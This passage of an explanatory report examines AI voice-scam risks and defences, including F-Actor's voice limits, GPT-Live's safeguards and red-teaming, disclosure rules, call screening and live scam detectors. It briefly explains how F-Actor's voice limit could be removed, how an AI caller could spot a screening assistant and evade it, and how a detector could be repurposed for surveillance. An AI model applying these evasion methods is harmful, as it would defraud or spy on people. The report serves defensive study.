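*F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) limits how a system can sound, whereas the limits described so far concern when a system acts or what it records. The full-duplex model lets its user choose the topic, the voice, who speaks first and roughly how often the model interrupts. The team trained and tested it on only 52 synthetic voices so that it would not imitate real people. They also expect its slightly artificial speech to make it harder to mistake for a person.

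Limiting a caller to 52 synthetic voices guards against voice cloning, a danger the format gate does not address. The most successful scam in Heiding and colleagues' survey used the cloned voice of a sister in distress, which such a caller could not copy. But many scams don't need a familiar voice, and the donation scam did nearly as well with a stranger's. An artificial sound is weak protection too, since many people gave ViKing what it asked for even though they said they had realised it was a machine.

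The restriction lowers quality somewhat. F-Actor's best versions scored about 3.4 on an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 3.8 for the synthetic conversations in its test set. Some of that gap probably comes from the model's small size and short training rather than the number of voices. The restriction more clearly limits the choice of voices. A person losing their voice to an illness could not use F-Actor to keep speaking in that voice, and a company could not give the model the voice of an actor it had hired.

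F-Actor's voice limit may also be easy to remove. The model receives its voice as a numerical description computed from five seconds of speech, so the public code already has an input where someone could supply a sample of another person's voice. Züfle and colleagues have also released the model, which took about two days to train on four A100 chips. A criminal could retrain it with more voices or pass its speech through a separate voice-changing program.

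A company that hosts a model on its own servers can enforce a voice list more firmly, because customers never receive the parameters. It can refuse uploaded samples, or accept one only after the speaker has confirmed it in a live call. It still can't control what customers do with the generated audio.

An experiment on the voice limit should first test whether F-Actor can copy voices outside its fixed set of 52. Researchers could give it samples of volunteers' voices and ask the volunteers' friends whether they recognise the output, before and after a day of retraining. They could then run a role-play like ViKing's in which the caller claims to be a colleague of the volunteer, using a fixed voice for half the calls and a copy of the colleague's voice for the rest. The difference in how many volunteers give away information would show how much protection the fixed voices provide.

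## What do disclosure, live checks and call screening add?

Disclosure rules and providers' live checks can stop some misuse by people who want to obey the law or depend on a commercial provider. A criminal who runs an open-weight model can avoid both, so the person who answers the phone needs their own defences. Software can already warn of a scam during a call, but it has to analyse the conversation to do so, and most of the published error rates come from synthetic calls or text.

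### What the provider checks

A fraudulent caller who uses GPT-Live has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. In ChatGPT, the model speaks in one of nine preset voices, so a user cannot simply upload a recording of someone's sister and speak in her voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model's launch in July, describes automatic checks on both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. A check that ran only after each reply would be too late, because the listener would already have heard the reply.

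The card includes two sets of safety scores, one from difficult recordings that users agreed to share and one from synthetic speech based on OpenAI's policies. These are the results for the two categories closest to the misuses discussed here, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Category and test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour, real users | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour, synthetic speech | 0.63 | 0.97 |
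| Personal data, real users | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Personal data, synthetic speech | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The comparison probably makes the new model look better than it is, because OpenAI built the first set around cases that the older models handled badly. OpenAI also cautions that the scores do not measure how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Neither set has a category for scams or impersonation. Some fraud may count as illicit behaviour, but the card does not break that category down. The tests also measure how the model answers its user, whereas in a phone scam the user is the criminal and the victim is someone else. A request for help stealing a password is easy to recognise, but an instruction to "call customers and confirm their identity" could come from a bank or a scammer posing as one.

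OpenAI looked for these problems by red-teaming, asking people to try to make the system misbehave. The testers covered impersonation, identifying speakers by voice, scams and manipulation, among other subjects. They worked without the live checks in order to test the model's own training. OpenAI found in early rounds that the model already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation, and the team then concentrated on areas such as sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI concludes that its fixes are robust, but it does not report how many scams the testers attempted or how many worked. The card also has no figures on how often the live checks miss a scam, how quickly they end one or how often they cut off an honest caller.

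The card dates from two months before OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers and telephone calls. It says that when GPT-Live delegates a task, the result reflects the safety training of the model that does the task. A developer who replaces OpenAI's background model with another therefore loses the protection of that model's safety training.

On 31 July, OpenAI added SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can detect, to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and its developer service. Anyone can check a supported audio file with a public tool, and organisations can build the check into their own software. A bank investigating a recorded call could use it to check whether the voice came from OpenAI. But the victim has no file to upload during the call, and OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rate for audio that has passed through a phone network. A missing watermark proves very little,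 since the caller may be human or using another company's model.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) proposes live watermarking on smartphones to defend against voice scams. The researchers collected genuine and artificial speech using the same ten lines, such as "This is Officer Paul from the IRS", so that a detector cannot pick out the artificial voices by their wording.

None of OpenAI's safeguards binds a person who runs PersonaPlex or another open-weight model privately.

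### Telling people that the caller is a machine

American law already restricts calls in an artificial voice. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids such calls to home lines without the recipient's prior consent, with some exceptions. In February 2024, the FCC clarified that the restrictions cover AI-generated voices, according to the legal news site JD Supra. An AI scam call would normally break this law, but the person who answers may still not know that the caller is a machine.

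The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposes that callers disclose their use of AI. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they would do so at the start of the call, and the rule would cover only outbound calls. An AI that answers a restaurant's phone would not have to identify itself. The proposal also exempts people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. It does not appear to have become a final rule.

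Some consumer advocates want to focus on the riskiest calls. EPIC's *APA Comments* distinguishes simple appointment reminders from calls in which an AI holds a conversation or copies a particular person's voice. It argues that the latter should require explicit consent, and it supports disclosure during the call. This distinction would avoid burdening a clinic that only makes reminder calls.

Some recent proposals would loosen federal robocall rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that in October 2025 the FCC proposed simplifying or removing several rules it considered outdated or harmful to consumers. In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the agency to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent, arguing that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls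 before midterms*). Critics pointed to a 2024 call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. According to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), an FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request.

Rules for phone companies may do more against criminals than disclosure, because a scammer with a private model still needs a phone company to carry the calls. As the FCC explains in a July 2026 proposal, phone companies must describe their efforts against robocalls in a federal database. Other phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there, so the FCC can cut off a company by removing it from the database.

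California's new rule covers customer service, including calls that customers make. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer-service AI as human, on the phone or online. A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes or a callback booked within one business day. A Texas bill would also require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*.

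Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *FEND* (2026), a paper on automated phone calls, predicts that such rules will make some AI systems disclose that they are AI.

There is little evidence on what people do once they know they are talking to an AI. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who talked to "Daniel", a property salesman, for several minutes before she realised he was an AI. An announcement would have let her hang up at once, but it might not protect someone who believes the caller's story. Most of ViKing's volunteers said they recognised the machine quickly, yet about half of all the volunteers gave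 it the requested information. By contrast, the AI label in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game lowered players' earnings, so a label can change how people behave.

None of these cases tested a spoken announcement, at the start of a scam call, that the caller is an AI. Researchers could repeat the ViKing role-play and have half of the callers begin with "I'm an AI assistant". The result would mainly matter for legal but pushy sales calls, since criminals would leave the announcement out. A missing announcement would not reveal a criminal's AI caller, because human callers don't announce that they are human.

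### Screening the call before anyone answers

A person who never speaks to the scammer does not have to judge the voice or the story. Many people already ignore unfamiliar numbers. Telecompetitor reports a survey by Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls, in which US consumers received an average of ten such calls a week. Ignoring every unfamiliar number is simple, but it also means missing a call from a hospital or a child's school.

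Phone makers are introducing assistants that can answer a call and ask who is calling and why. The phone's owner reads the reply and decides whether to pick up. If a scammer claims to be the owner's sister with an urgent problem, the owner sees the claim as text and doesn't hear a frightened imitation of the sister's voice. But a scammer can prepare a plausible answer, and an honest caller in a hurry may hang up.

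Callers are also learning to recognise call-screening assistants. *FEND* studies how an AI caller can work out what has answered the phone, and its tests include 1,000 calls from a commercial service. An honest company might use this to save its message for a person, but a scammer could use it to give the assistant a bland explanation and begin the scam only when the owner picks up.

The screening software would need to do more than detect synthetic speech. According to the paper, most robocalls use recordings of human speech, which a synthetic-speech detector should let through.

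### Warning the person during the call

If the scammer does reach someone, software can still check the call for signs of fraud. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that analyses the sound without a transcript. It gives its first score after ten seconds and updates that score every two seconds.

The team used the AUC, a standard measure of ranking, to assess how well the scores separate scams from legitimate calls. The AUC is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen scam call a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate call. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would produce 1.

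On 320 synthetic English calls, half of them scams, the AUC rose as the system heard more of each call.

| Audio heard | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.953 |
| 20 seconds | 0.984 |
| 40 seconds | 0.990 |
| 60 seconds | 0.996 |

Waiting a full minute improves the ranking, but by then the victim may already have answered several questions. The synthetic calls may also have been unusually easy to tell apart. A simple program that used only the length of each call reached an AUC of 0.86 when the team combined three versions of it, so the scam scripts evidently differed from the others in length. On a larger set of 7,021 Mandarin calls, the new system was right only 71% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every call a scam and 84% for a much larger model that reasons about the audio.

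Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when scams are rare. When Vo and colleagues' system was set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it missed an average of 3.3% of scams and flagged 3.3% of harmless calls in the English data. If it performed as well on 10,000 real calls, of which 100 were scams, it would catch about 97 scams but also flag about 330 harmless calls. Fewer than one in four alerts would be right, and people might start to ignore them.

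Developers can raise the score needed for an alert to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more scams. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a related system, which protects AI voice agents from malicious callers by looking for lines such as a false claim to be the system administrator. At a low threshold, the system missed 1.55% of the malicious clips and wrongly flagged 0.45% of the harmless ones. At a high threshold, it missed 5.56% and flagged no harmless clips. Actors recorded the clips in a studio, and the team has not tested the system on telephone audio. At the default setting, four of the seven malicious clips it missed had a lot of background noise.

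Legitimate calls that resemble scams may be the most confusing. For example, a real police officer may ask for personal details and sound urgent. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) describes a Korean project that collected 14,030 real voice phishing conversations from the national police. To reduce false alarms, its developers added dialogues modelled on genuine calls from investigators to the public.

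Other projects try to predict what the scammer will do next. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) uses language models to label the tactic in each of a scammer's remarks, such as gathering information or demanding money. The models' agreement with one another scored 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while two human experts scored 0.69 with each other. The models may therefore agree on a label even when the purpose of a remark is unclear. There is also nothing left to predict if the caller demands a ransom in the first sentence.

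Prediction can make a warning more convincing. In an experiment with a simulated scam call, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that AI notices raised people's suspicion and kept it high. Predictions of the scammer's next move did the most to turn that suspicion into certainty. If a phone warns "They will probably ask for a code next" and the caller then does, the victim has good reason to believe the warning.

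Ordinary phones already have such warnings. Google's *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?* (2025) announces AI software for its Pixel phones that runs on the phone itself, detects suspicious behaviour during a call and alerts the user. The paper's summary gives no error rates. Hossain and colleagues tested text-based systems, and the best instruction-trained model missed 4.5% of the scam conversations in one collection. Its other scores imply that about 15% of its alerts were false.

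### Listening in to stop a scam

A live scam detector reasons over partial speech and may do so without the caller's knowledge, which would make it a form of covert monitoring. Analysing speech before it is finished is easier to justify for scam detection than for eavesdropping, because a warning is useless once the victim has read out the password. But most of the people the detector monitors are innocent, and a false alarm may make someone distrust a friend, a doctor or a bank.

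In 2024, the FCC asked the public whether live detection of AI voices would threaten the privacy of the people on the call, according to TransNexus' *FCC proposes rules and an inquiry on AI and robocalls*. Developers have several partial solutions to this problem.

| Answer | What it protects | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector on the phone | No company needs to receive the conversation | The other speaker may not know about the analysis |
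| Ask both speakers for consent | Both know that software is listening | A scammer can refuse, or avoid suspicious words |
| Delete the audio at once | Nobody can search or steal it later | The victim has no recording to show the bank or police |
| Remove personal details first | An outside model learns less about the speakers | The details may be part of the evidence |

Running the detector on the phone is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on a company keeping its promises, but it limits the size of the model. Vo and colleagues' system has about 95 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and processes speech much faster than people talk. But they tested it only on server hardware, and the larger model that did better on the Mandarin calls would be harder to fit on a phone.

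Vo and colleagues' design analyses ten seconds of sound at a time and combines the resulting scores, so a phone could delete each stretch of audio soon after scoring it and keep only a short list of numbers. Nobody could reconstruct the conversation from that list. They recommend consent, secure processing and limits on data retention. They also oppose blocking calls automatically and prefer to have a person review the result or to check it against a set policy.

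Where the law requires everyone on a call to consent to interception, the phone's owner may not be able to approve the analysis alone. A spoken notice would solve this problem for honest callers and might persuade some scammers to hang up, but others would use more careful scripts.

*One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes a tool that removes private information before a model checks for a scam, and lets users choose how much to remove. A stricter setting could hide useful clues. If the tool deletes every mention of a social security number, the model may not detect that the caller asked for one. Hossain and colleagues instead use federated learning, in which many devices improve a shared model by sending updates to it rather than their users' conversations. This protects the training data, but the finished model still has to process each new call.

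A scam detector can be retrained for other purposes. Vo and colleagues' method needs only one label for each training call, "fraudulent" or "legitimate". A company with recordings of past calls could change the labels to "complained" and "did not complain", and train the same design to identify customers likely to complain early. An abusive partner could set up a phone to report on its owner's calls instead of warning the owner. Sending alerts only to the person holding the phone, and letting that person switch them off, would make the second misuse harder.

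### Hanging up and calling back

People can also check a caller without any AI. They can end the call, find the organisation's number on a bank card or an old bill, and ring it themselves. If the caller claimed to be a relative, they can ring that relative's usual number or ask someone else in the family. The scammer then loses any advantage gained from a cloned voice, quick replies or constant pressure, whichever model they used.

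The number for calling back has to come from somewhere other than the call, because scammers can fake the number on the screen or give the victim one that leads back to them. Using a different phone is safer still, because malware like that in IBM's demonstration might also interfere with the second call. If a relative can't be reached, a family can use a code word agreed in advance, which someone with only a recording of the relative's voice would not know.

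Calling back takes time, and someone may wait in a bank's phone queue to check a warning that turns out to be genuine. It also works only if the victim doubts the caller or makes a rule of calling back every time. Scammers try to prevent both. One of the scam lines in *Ultrasound Watermark* is "Do not hang up or your case will be automatically escalated."

The case for calling back rests mostly on this reasoning, since none of the phone-scam experiments described here tested it directly. The nearest evidence is from Figueiredo and colleagues, whose warnings more than halved the share of volunteers who gave away information. But Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, reports little evidence that companies' security training works against social engineering. The volunteers got their warning as part of a short role-play, while an employee may have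 to remember a course taken months earlier.

A better test would give half the volunteers a specific rule, to call back before revealing anything confidential, and the other half only a general warning. It should also include genuine calls, to measure how much the rule delays legitimate business. Companies can also forbid staff to reset a password or change a supplier's bank details during an incoming call, so that employees don't have to judge whether the voice is real.
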